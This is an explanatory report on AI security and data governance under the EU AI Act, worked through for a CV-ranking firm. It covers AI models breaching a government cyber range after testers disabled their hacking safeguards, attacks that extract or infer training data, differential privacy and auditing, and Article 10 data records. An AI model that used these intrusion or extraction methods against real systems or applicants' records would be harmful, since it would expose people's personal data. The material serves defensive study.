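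Gardhouse and colleagues contrast the code's extensive requirements with the Act's relatively limited coverage of malicious misuse. But the code is mainly meant to prevent theft from the largest developers. It has no guidance for a small firm on protecting a recruitment product built on their models, so ETSI's baseline is the better starting point for the ranking firm.

### AI attackers on a hardened network

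All these controls depend on ordinary computers and networks being secure, and AI models have become much better at breaking into them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a much harder simulation. AISI and the security company SpecterOps spent five months building the network, called Zero Energy, without deliberately leaving a way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity authority, reviewed the design.

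Each model started on a computer connected to the network, with no password for the network, and had to recover the hash of an administrator's password, which would give it control of the Windows machines in the research department. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. If its true success rate were below 78%, 12 successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

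The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. But as Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains, several conditions made the attack easier:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- Automated protection ran on the computers, but no security team or AI defender watched for intruders or responded.
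- A Windows feature that protects passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most companies use. Some real networks may be easier targets because, unlike this one, they have users to deceive and forgotten old systems that often give attackers a way in. Human guidance or a larger budget could also have improved the models' results.

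The security company Irregular tested how well GPT-6 Astra could break into real systems. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What is "appropriate to the risks" now?

Article 15 requires security solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", according to the European Commission's page on the article. The AISI results make it harder for a small firm to argue that its CVs are safe because nobody would spend weeks of expert work to reach them. The median attack cost $168, less than the $1,000 budget RAND assigns to an amateur, although the models did the kind of original research that used to require experts. RAND's levels link an attacker's skill to budget and staff, and capable models weaken that link.

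The firm's risk has risen less than the test might suggest, because the public versions of these models have safeguards. But criminals may find ways around those safeguards, or use comparable models without safeguards once these are available to download. The high-risk rules apply to recruitment only from December 2027, so the firm should plan for the attackers it will face then.

A network with people defending it may fare better than those in Zero Energy, which tested mainly prevention. Nobody was there to respond during the attacks, which typically lasted 15 hours. For attacks specific to AI, Article 15 calls for detection and response as well as prevention, where appropriate, and the same approach makes sense for the whole network. The ranking firm could pay an outside service to monitor its network around the clock, install security updates within days, and keep the weights and CVs on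 systems that no single administrator account controls. The results don't show how well such monitoring would have worked against these models, so the firm should test it with a simulated attack.

Constantin reports that the NCSC responded to the results by urging organisations to reassess their resilience now. The European Commission had already promised a secure platform where organisations in critical sectors, such as health and finance, can test AI tools, in its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026. The plan also encourages organisations generally to use AI to find and fix weaknesses faster.

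### Proofs for supporting software

AI can also help remove software weaknesses before attackers find them. Most software testing tries only some of the possible inputs. Even fuzzing, a common security test that feeds a program huge numbers of random or altered files and watches for crashes, can't try every file. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof, which a computer checks step by step, to show that a program has a certain property for every permitted input. These proofs used to take experts years, so few projects attempted them.

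Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that pass data to the libraries, and show that the compiled programs exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of one type of processor (RISC-V) running Linux.

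Such a proof would be valuable for the ranking firm's PDF reader, which opens files from strangers. A memory error in the reader can let an attacker take control of the server with a specially built CV. The proof would rule out memory errors for every file below the size limit, as long as the firm used the library as the proof assumes. The firm would need further proofs if it called other functions or ran the library on a different processor.

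The proofs also cover only the properties someone specified. A PDF reader that never crashes could still drop the second column of a CV or pass white text to the language model. Proofs about libraries would not have fixed the misconfigured router in AISI's network or stopped an employee from copying the weights. They reduce the number of ways into a system, but the firm still has to control access and watch for intruders.

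## What personal data can a trained model leak, and how is the leak measured?

The ranking firm's trained model may retain details of particular CVs in its weights, and an outsider can sometimes recover them with well-chosen queries. The model holds far less than the firm's database, which would give a thief who copied it every CV.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, distinguish memorisation from extraction. A model has memorised a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct it by examining the model in any way. Extraction means getting the model to output the memorised data. For example, someone might type "You can reach Maria Keller at" and receive a former applicant's phone number.

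In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. That fact alone can be sensitive. If a firm trained a model only on job applications to one hospital, a manager elsewhere who had an employee's CV could find out that she had applied there.

In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record and tries to infer the rest. They might submit ten versions of a CV, each with a different reason for a career gap, and see which one the model's output suggests was in the training data. The results are hard to interpret because a disability can be inferred from a scholarship for disabled students even if the applicant was not in the training data. Testers therefore compare the attacker's success on people in the training data with success on similar people outside it. Only the difference is a leak of training data, although a correct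 guess can harm people in either group.

The risk also depends on what the attacker can access. A product that returns only a score can't reveal a phone number in its output, but its scores may still allow membership inference. Anyone who obtains the weights can query the model directly.

### Recovering training text

In the usual extraction test, researchers give a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Models normally choose each token partly at random, so Cooper and colleagues calculated the probability of the exact continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Even if every token had a 90% chance, all 50 would be correct only 0.5% of the time (0.9 to the power of 50). They counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts.

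The researchers applied this test to 200 books and 14 downloadable models, moving through each book ten characters at a time. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a large collection of pirated books, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Passages with at least a 50% chance of exact reproduction covered 43% of the first Harry Potter book and 0.12% of the novel *Sandman Slim*. A model with a low average rate of memorisation may therefore still reproduce a particular person's record.

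These extractions are very unlikely to be lucky guesses. When Cooper and colleagues tested a novel published after the model's training, no passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations had even a 10⁻¹³% probability of being generated. Commercial products also leak. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used plain requests to recover 76.8% of one book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, though most of their experiments yielded 10% or less.

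Tests for exact matches also miss some leaks. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports a passage that the model had no chance of reproducing exactly but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five token changes. A description of someone's illness can reveal as much with one word changed, although a phone number with one wrong digit is useless.

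A CV may appear in the training data only once, whereas famous books appear all over the web. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how much repetition affects what a model leaks. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion weights on data that contained 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated 1 to 50 times. Then they gave each model the text that came before an address or number and checked whether the model produced that address or number.

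LLaMA-3.2-1B leaked 16.4% of the values that appeared five times in its training data, 64.4% of those that appeared ten times and 94.7% of those that appeared 20 times. Gemma-3-1B leaked only 7.7% at 20 repetitions but 61.7% at 50. To check that repetition was the cause, the researchers also trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 values at different frequencies. It leaked none when they appeared once, 36% at five repetitions and 90% at ten.

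An applicant who applies for 20 jobs through the ranking firm's customers could easily appear 20 times in its records. Deleting duplicate CVs and removing contact details before training would be simple precautions. Noor and colleagues' rates may not carry over to the firm's model, partly because the experiment used small models that had also learned to pick out personal details as one of their tasks.

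A model can also partly memorise a value without revealing it. Testers measure this with exposure, which compares the true value with other candidates:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true value)

If the model assigns the true phone number the highest probability among 1,024 candidates, the number's exposure is 10. If the number ranks 512th, its exposure is 1, which is what a typical number would get by chance.

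### Finding out who was in the data

Models usually have a lower loss on examples they have trained on. A low loss alone is weak evidence that a particular CV was in the training data, because a conventional CV is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it. In stronger attacks, the attacker therefore trains reference models, some with the CV in their data and some without, and checks which group's loss on the CV is closer to the target model's.

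An attack's average accuracy is a poor measure of the harm it can do. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training data. The true-positive rate is the share of the 100 members that the attack identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of the 9,900 non-members that it wrongly identifies as members.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 60% | 10% |
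| False-positive rate | 40% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members | 60% | 55% |
| Members named | 60 | 10 |
| Non-members wrongly named | 3,960 | about 10 |
| Chance that a named person was a member | 1.5% | about 50% |

Attack A is more accurate on average, but the attacker learns almost nothing about any one person, while Attack B exposes ten people with fair confidence. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues therefore argued in 2022 that researchers should report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. The area under the curve (AUC), which the sepsis studies also used, has the same weakness as average accuracy because it combines results from all false-positive rates.

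Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether strong attacks work on language models trained from scratch. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights and used 128 reference models for each attack. When the models saw each text once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size.

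Repetition again increased the risk. Over ten passes through the same data, the AUC for a model with 140 million weights rose from 0.573 to 0.797. But at the lowest false-positive rates, the attack found fewer members after some later passes than after earlier ones, so the AUC alone would have been misleading.

Fine-tuned models are much more exposed. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) attacked a model with 1 billion weights after fine-tuning it in several ways. Without privacy protection, the attacks' average AUC was 0.98 on data unlike the model's original training text and 1.00 on similar data. These results are more relevant to the ranking firm than the reassuring results from large-scale pretraining, because the firm fine-tunes a downloaded model on its CVs.

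An attacker who can tell that a text was in the training data (membership inference) can't necessarily get the model to reproduce it (extraction). Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack most confidently identified as training data, 713 were. Yet an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of them. In Noor and colleagues' experiment, one membership score was barely better than chance at predicting which values the models would reveal (an AUC of 0.544), and even the best score had an AUC of only 0.691. The firm therefore needs to test for both kinds of leak.

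### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit that applies to every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, D a data set, and D′ the same data set with one record added or removed. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S] + δ

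The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. If both were zero, the record would have no effect, so the model could learn nothing from it.

The definition directly limits membership inference. Let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to conclude that a certain CV was in the data. If the CV was there, the probability of S is the attack's true-positive rate, and if it wasn't, the probability is the false-positive rate. So

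true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Applying the definition to the opposite conclusion gives a second limit, which matters when ε is large. With a δ of 0.00001 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the two limits together allow an attacker to find at most these shares of members:

| ε | Largest possible share of members found |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
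| 8 | 99.97% |

At an epsilon of 8, differential privacy guarantees almost no protection, but real attacks can perform worse than the guarantee allows. Marek and colleagues' strongest attack had an average AUC of 0.73 to 0.78 at this setting. That still poses a considerable privacy risk, but the AUC is much lower than without protection.

Differential privacy's guarantee covers one record at a time. If an applicant's CV appears eight times and ε is 1 per record, the guarantee for that applicant can be as weak as ε = 8. The firm should therefore group each person's CVs and apply the guarantee to the whole group. Differential privacy also doesn't stop a model from learning general patterns, so someone could still make the guess based on a scholarship.

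### Clipping, noise and the privacy budget

The standard method of private training is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). A gradient shows how a small change in each weight would affect the model's loss on an example. Ordinary training adjusts the weights using the average gradient of a batch of examples. DP-SGD changes this process as follows:

1. It builds each batch at random, including every record with the same probability q.
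2. It calculates a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length c. If c is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ × c.
5. It updates the weights with the noisy total and adds the step's privacy loss to a running account.

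With clipping, even a very unusual CV can't shift the total by more than c, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. Each step still leaks a little information, so the developer sets a privacy budget and stops training before exceeding it.

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, give a simple formula for the total loss L after T steps, together with the highest accuracy it allows a membership attack on equal numbers of members and non-members:

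L = T × ln(1 + q² × (e^(1/σ²) − 1))

highest accuracy = ½ + ½ × √((e^L − 1) / (e^L + 3))

Suppose the firm has 100,000 CVs and trains for 1,000 steps on about 1,000 CVs each, so q is 0.01. With σ = 1, L is 0.17 and no attack can be more than 60.6% accurate. Doubling the noise lowers the limit to 54.2%. Training four times as long with the original noise raises it to 72.3%. (L is not the same as ε. Accounting software uses more precise versions of this calculation and converts the result to ε and δ.)

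### The cost in performance

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights, entirely with DP-SGD. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Each of the 100,000 training steps used a batch of about 518,000 sequences. DP-SGD adds noise once per batch, so larger batches mean less noise per example, but they also require more computation.

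| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 1.5B (2019, not private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. However, with private training they detected no memorisation in about a million samples of training text.

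Diwan, Wang and Alabi suspected that random samples had missed the text most at risk, so in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* they tested 14,460 sequences that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for the non-private Gemma 2 2B. This doesn't contradict VaultGemma's privacy guarantee, which treats every copy of a sequence as a separate record. The researchers couldn't check VaultGemma's own training data, so they don't know how often each sequence appeared in it.

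Google has since worked on tools for private fine-tuning. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* presents free software for clipping, noise, accounting and auditing. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) demonstrates its use on companies' own data. Private fine-tuning costs much less than training a model from scratch, but it protects only the fine-tuning data, and anything the downloaded model had already memorised stays in it.

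In Noor and colleagues' experiment, differentially private fine-tuning with an epsilon of 5 stopped all 9,600 extraction attempts. These included 960 attempts on values that appeared 50 times, for which the formal guarantee provides almost no protection. Clipping gradients without adding noise delayed leaks in some models, but it raised Gemma-3-1B's extraction rate from 61.7% to 83.3% for values that appeared 50 times.

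This protection reduced the models' accuracy. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Gemma-2-2B fell from 86.5% to 73.8% and LLaMA-3.2-1B from 78.8% to 47.4%. Guessing among the three answers would score about 33%. The firm would have to measure the loss of accuracy on its own rankings, including for small groups of applicants, since private training can also affect fairness.

Private training can also make a model's statements less accurate. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles, some of them about recent AI products, and had it write articles on the same topics. For the AI topics, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% after private fine-tuning with an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% with an epsilon of 8. The model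 scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning. The drop at an epsilon of 16 could be due to chance, but people who checked a sample of the generated articles also found more unsupported claims in those from the private model. A ranking model that writes a short summary of each applicant might invent qualifications more often if the firm trained it privately.

DP-SGD may give the firm more protection than it needs. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that DP-SGD protects against an attacker who has the weights, whereas users of a deployed model see only its outputs. The firm could instead add noise to the outputs, but each answer would use up some of the privacy budget, and the noise would not protect the training data if someone stole the weights.

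### Auditing a privacy claim

A proof gives an upper limit on ε if the software does what the proof assumes. An audit gives a lower limit by attacking the model. If the lower limit is above the upper one, something is wrong. *UniAud* (2025) notes that a mistake in sampling, clipping or adding noise can make the real risk higher than the developer claims.

The audit uses the earlier inequality to calculate a lower bound on ε from an attack's results. If δ is negligible, ε must be at least the natural logarithm of the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate. For an attack that finds 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this bound is ln(100), or about 4.6, before allowing for sampling error. But if the auditor tested only 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the false-positive rate is based on a single false positive. Allowing for sampling error in both rates,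 the auditor can be 95% confident only that ε is at least 2.7. With 100,000 of each, the figure is 4.4.

Early audits required training a model hundreds of times, with and without a chosen record, which takes far too much computation for a large model. Steinke and colleagues found a way to audit using a single training run. The auditor prepares many test records, called canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries were included, starting with those the model fits best and worst, and may skip the rest. If the training is differentially private with negligible δ, the chance of a correct guess is at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1), which is 73% when ε is 1.

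Suppose the ranking firm's auditor makes 200 guesses and gets 170 right. This 85% accuracy corresponds to an epsilon of 1.7, with 95% confidence that epsilon is at least 1.4. Even 200 correct guesses would show only that epsilon is at least 4.2, so a small audit can't show that epsilon is very large.

Steinke and colleagues tested their method on an image classifier with a proven epsilon of at most 4. Their audit, in which the auditor could watch the weights change throughout training, showed that epsilon was at least 1.8. The true value could be anywhere in between, because the proven bound may be too loose or the attack too weak.

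Later work has tried to narrow this gap. Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the auditor include one canary from each of several small sets, then guess which ones were included. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) reports better estimates from one run. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) focuses on designing canaries that are easy to detect and don't interfere with one another.

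An outside auditor often receives a finished model and can't add canaries to its training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes comparing known training records with other records and correcting for differences between the two groups. The correction matters because an attack could succeed just by recognising dates if the training CVs are from before 2025 and the others are from 2026. Hayes and colleagues warn that this flaw undermines earlier studies that reported AUCs of around 0.8.

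Marek and colleagues report average AUCs of 0.61 and 0.64 for models with an epsilon of 0.1. If the members and non-members were otherwise alike, differential privacy would allow an AUC of at most about 0.55, because swapping a member for a non-member changes only two records. The excess could come from chance, from choosing the attack's settings after seeing the results, or from a fault in the private training. An auditor who found such a gap between the measured AUC and the limit for the ranking firm's model should repeat the test with new canaries and check the code before relying on either number.

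### Federated learning and synthetic data

In federated learning, each of the firm's customers would train a copy of the model on its own computers and send back only the changes to the weights. The firm would combine the changes without ever receiving a CV. This removes one large database that criminals could steal, but the updates can leak data too. In a simple model with one layer, the gradient for the weights on a single CV is the CV's numbers multiplied by the model's error, and the gradient for the constant term is the error itself. Dividing the first by the second recovers the CV's numbers exactly. Ligeng Zhu and colleagues showed in 2019 that attackers can also reconstruct images and text from the gradients of deeper networks.

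Larger batches make reconstruction harder, and so does secure aggregation, which uses encryption so the firm sees only the sum of many customers' updates. Neither prevents the finished model from memorising a CV, so the firm would still need to add noise and test the model for leaks.

Synthetic data are records that a model generates after learning from real ones. The firm could train on synthetic CVs or give them to outside researchers. However, a generator that has memorised a real CV may reproduce it. A filter for exact copies would miss the CV if the generator had changed the name.

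If the firm trains the generator with differential privacy, the privacy guarantee also covers all of the generator's output, because further processing can't weaken the guarantee unless someone uses the original data again. *DP-OPD* (2026) describes a method in which a privately trained model writes text and a smaller model then learns from that text without added noise. The noise in the generator's training still lowers the quality of the text. Rare qualifications may disappear from synthetic CVs, since a private generator can learn little from the one or two applicants who have them.

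## What must developers know and record about their data?

Managers created the ranking firm's hiring records to fill vacancies, and probably none expected a model to learn from the results. Article 10 of the AI Act requires the firm to find out what such records contain and whether they suit the task. The article covers training data, which the model learns from; validation data, which developers use to choose settings; and testing data, which they hold back to measure the finished system.

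### The duties in Article 10

The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Paragraph 2 lists eight matters that a provider's data governance must address. Paragraph 3 requires the data to suit the task and represent the people concerned well enough, and requires the provider to keep errors and gaps to a minimum. Paragraph 4 requires data sets to reflect the places, people and circumstances for which the provider intends the system. The amendment left these three paragraphs unchanged but replaced paragraph 5, on using sensitive data to test for bias, with similar rules in a new Article 4a.

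The ranking firm could keep a record like this for each data set:

| Duty | Entry in the firm's record |
|---|---|
| Design choices | Text of CVs in German and English, without photographs; version 4.2 |
| Origin and original purpose | 20,000 applications to 64 employers, January 2016 to December 2025, for particular vacancies; consent or other legal basis for reuse in legal file 12 |
| Labelling, cleaning and other preparation | "Suitable" means that the employer made an offer; no duplicates or contact details |
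| Assumptions | An offer shows that the applicant could do the job |
| Availability, quantity and suitability | 15,000 records for office and sales jobs but only 90 for nursing, so not for ranking nurses |
| Possible biases | Employers made offers to 11% of applicants under 50 and 6% of older ones |
| Measures against bias | Two recruiters to reassess 500 rejected applicants aged 50 or over |
| Gaps and how to fill them | Few certificates from outside the EU; request more records from two customers |
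| Setting of use (paragraph 4) | Private employers in Germany |
| Retention and responsibility | Delete by 31 December 2027; head of data responsible |

The last row goes beyond Article 10. Article 17, on quality management, covers data retention and staff responsibilities, and the GDPR limits how long the firm may keep personal data.

The entries on labels and assumptions deserve the most thought. Suppose five of 100 applicants could do a job well, but the employer has one vacancy. If "suitable" means "received an offer", the training data label four of the five good applicants as unsuitable. The model then learns partly from luck and the manager's taste. A label such as "invited to interview" would mislabel fewer good applicants, although it would still reflect the recruiter's preferences.

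In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. One question asks which features of a candidate the provider assumes will predict job performance. The provider could partly answer it with an ablation test, which removes one item from each CV, such as the dates of a career break, and measures how much the scores change. Other questions cover how the provider checked translations and whether the people who labelled the data knew the occupation.

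The toolkit is for providers that use another company's language model without training it further, and its questions on Article 10 concern testing data. Paragraph 6 of that article limits the duties to testing data when development doesn't involve training a model. It's debatable whether this limit applies to a system built on a pre-trained model, since the model itself was trained. The ranking firm fine-tunes its model on CVs, so it must document its training and validation data too.

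The firm could complete every row of the table and still fail paragraph 3 because its data are unsuitable. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) extracted 87 requirements from Articles 9 to 15 and found that only a minority directly address risks specific to AI. Most require a process or a document.

### "To the best extent possible"

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required data sets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Hardly any large data set could meet that standard, and the legislators softened it. Under the final text, data must still be relevant, but they need only be "sufficiently" representative, and the provider has to avoid errors and gaps "to the best extent possible". The summary on the Commission's website omits both qualifiers, but it isn't legally binding.

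The phrase still requires more than a reasonable effort. Suppose an old PDF reader garbled the employment dates in 600 of the firm's 20,000 records. If the firm still has the original files, it can extract the dates again and would struggle to justify leaving them wrong. If it has lawfully deleted the files, it can't correct the dates, but it can exclude the records or document the gap.

The firm also needs to know how many errors remain. If recruiters recheck a random sample of 400 labels and find 24 wrong, the estimated error rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.7% to 8.3%. The full data set would contain roughly 700 to 1,700 wrong labels. The Act sets no maximum error rate, so the firm must decide whether that many errors could affect the ranking, and must explain its decision.

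Completeness depends on the system's purpose. A CV without hobbies is complete enough for ranking accountants, but one without a work history probably isn't. The Spanish data protection authority, AEPD, similarly ties data quality in general to the intended purpose in a specific context. Under Recital 67 of the Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the duty should not affect the use of privacy-preserving techniques. Removing names and addresses therefore doesn't make the firm's data set unlawfully incomplete.

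### A representativeness check

The firm can check whether its records are representative by comparing them with the people who apply. Suppose it groups applicants by where they got their school certificates and holds back a random tenth of the records for testing. Suppose also that one applicant in ten is suitable. The miss rate is the share of suitable applicants whom the system wrongly rejects.

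| Certificate from | Training and test records | Share of records | Share of current applicants | Suitable applicants in test set | Missed by the system | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18,400 | 92% | 80% | 184 | 37 | 15–27% |
| Elsewhere in the EU | 1,400 | 7% | 14% | 14 | 3 | 5–51% |
| Outside the EU | 200 | 1% | 6% | 2 | 1 | 1–99% |

People with certificates from outside the EU are six times as common among applicants as in the records. A worse problem, shown in the last column, is that the firm knows almost nothing about how the system treats them. The test set has two suitable people from this group, so their measured miss rate can only be 0, 50 or 100%.

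The firm needs about p × (1 − p) × (1.96 / m)² suitable applicants, where p is the expected miss rate and m is the acceptable margin of error. For a miss rate of 20% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 62. Since one applicant in ten is suitable, the firm needs about 620 test records from this group, more than three times as many as it has for training and testing combined.

Matching each group's share of applicants wouldn't be enough either. Even if 6% of the 20,000 records (1,200) came from this group, the test set would contain only about 12 suitable people. "Sufficiently representative" should therefore mean enough people in each group as well as the right proportions. Copying existing records wouldn't help, because copies contain no new information about errors.

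Under paragraph 3, a combination of data sets can meet the standard, so the firm could add records from a recruitment agency that places many foreign graduates. It would have to check that the agency defines "suitable" the same way. Until it has enough records, it should tell employers that it can't vouch for these applicants' scores and recommend that a recruiter read their CVs.

Current applicants are a sensible comparison group when the firm serves its existing customers, but a Portuguese hospital would attract different applicants. Paragraph 4 would require the firm to repeat the check before selling there. Checks by ethnic origin or health would need sensitive data, which Article 4a restricts.

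### Datasheets and lineage

A datasheet is a short document that accompanies a data set and explains why someone created it, what it contains, how they collected and prepared it, and which uses suit it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2018, borrowing it from the electronics industry, where components come with similar sheets. Most of the entries in the firm's record would belong in a datasheet.

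A provenance record shows where a CV came from. Lineage tracking adds a history of every change, showing which PDF reader extracted the text, which program removed the phone number, who assigned the label, and which versions of the data set and model used the result. If the firm learned that one employer's software marked all applicants "rejected" whenever it cancelled a vacancy, the firm could use lineage to find the affected records and every model trained on them, whereas a datasheet alone would show only that the employer was a source.

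Buscemi and colleagues include lineage, data set versions, datasheets and deletion policies among the things an assessor should check. They classify all four as controls, which are checks on procedures and documents, and classify the search for gaps in representation as a test. An assessor needs both, because a well-kept history of a data set can't show whether it includes enough foreign graduates, for example.

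The European Union's 2026 amendments let small and medium-sized firms, and some slightly larger ones, provide their technical documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission has to create. The data still have to meet the same standard.

### What the standards add

The ISO/IEC 5259 series, from two international standards organisations, covers data quality for machine learning. CEN-CENELEC has published draft European versions of the first two parts: *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-1* (2024), which introduces the series and its terms, and *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2* (2024), which contains the data quality measures. A simple measure of completeness is the share of required values that are present, so 19,400 usable work histories in 20,000 records would score 97%.

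The next two parts are about organisation. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024) sets requirements for managing data quality but leaves the detailed methods and metrics to the user. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024) describes a process that includes labelling training data. The series can help the ranking firm calculate and report its 97%, but the firm still has to decide whether 97% is good enough for ranking people.

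A draft European standard, prEN 18284, is more closely tied to Article 10. According to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), it will define metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. ETUC also describes a companion draft on bias. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) shows that both drafts were still under development in July 2026.

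James Davenport, who leads the drafting group, outlined a June 2025 version in his slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025). They list separate chapters for raw data and for labels, followed by others on releasing, maintaining and retiring a data set. The draft also calls for "semantic independence" of testing data, which probably means that test examples shouldn't repeat the training examples in slightly different words. If someone sends nearly the same CV to 20 employers, a random split of the ranking firm's data may put some copies in the training set and others in the test set, making the system look more accurate than it is. The firm should keep all of one person's applications in the same set.

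Some of the hardest questions in Article 10 are about values. *Standardised bias* points out that the article leaves much of the technical detail on bias to standards bodies. These bodies can define how to calculate a gap between two groups' miss rates, but deciding how large a gap applicants should have to accept is as much a political choice as a technical one.

### How complete is documentation in practice?

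Published data sets tend to lack several of the details that Article 10 makes important. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined data sets on four public repositories and found that 92% had a description of their contents and 90% gave the number of records. Only 19% stated when the data were collected, and 8% had information about the data collectors and their pay. Of the data sets about people, 5% had information about consent.

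The repository seems to affect what uploaders record about their data. On one repository, every data set had information about missing values, while on another none did. Sites may get a detail more often if they ask for it when someone uploads a data set.

Research papers that introduce data sets do somewhat better. *CroissantMiner* (2026) checked 602 of them for 30 items from a standard format for describing machine-learning data. The papers documented an average of 19.2 items, or 64%. More than 99% gave basic details such as the data set's name and creator, and more than 90% discussed limitations. Details of the collection period, missing data and how the researchers had filled in missing values each appeared in fewer than 25% of the papers.

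Both studies measured whether information was present, which is easier to check than whether it was true. They also covered public data, so a firm's private records may be better or worse documented. For the ranking firm, omitting the collection period would be a serious problem, because hiring decisions from 2016 may reflect jobs and preferences that have since changed. The firm could easily record the period at the start but might be unable to reconstruct it ten years later.

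### The public summary for general-purpose models

The ranking firm can document its own CVs, but it knows much less about the text used to train the language model it downloaded. The Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give firms that build on those models some information about them and their data. Punzi and colleagues point out that the fuller technical documentation goes only to the authorities. So the ranking firm may have to negotiate for more information in its written agreement with the supplier.

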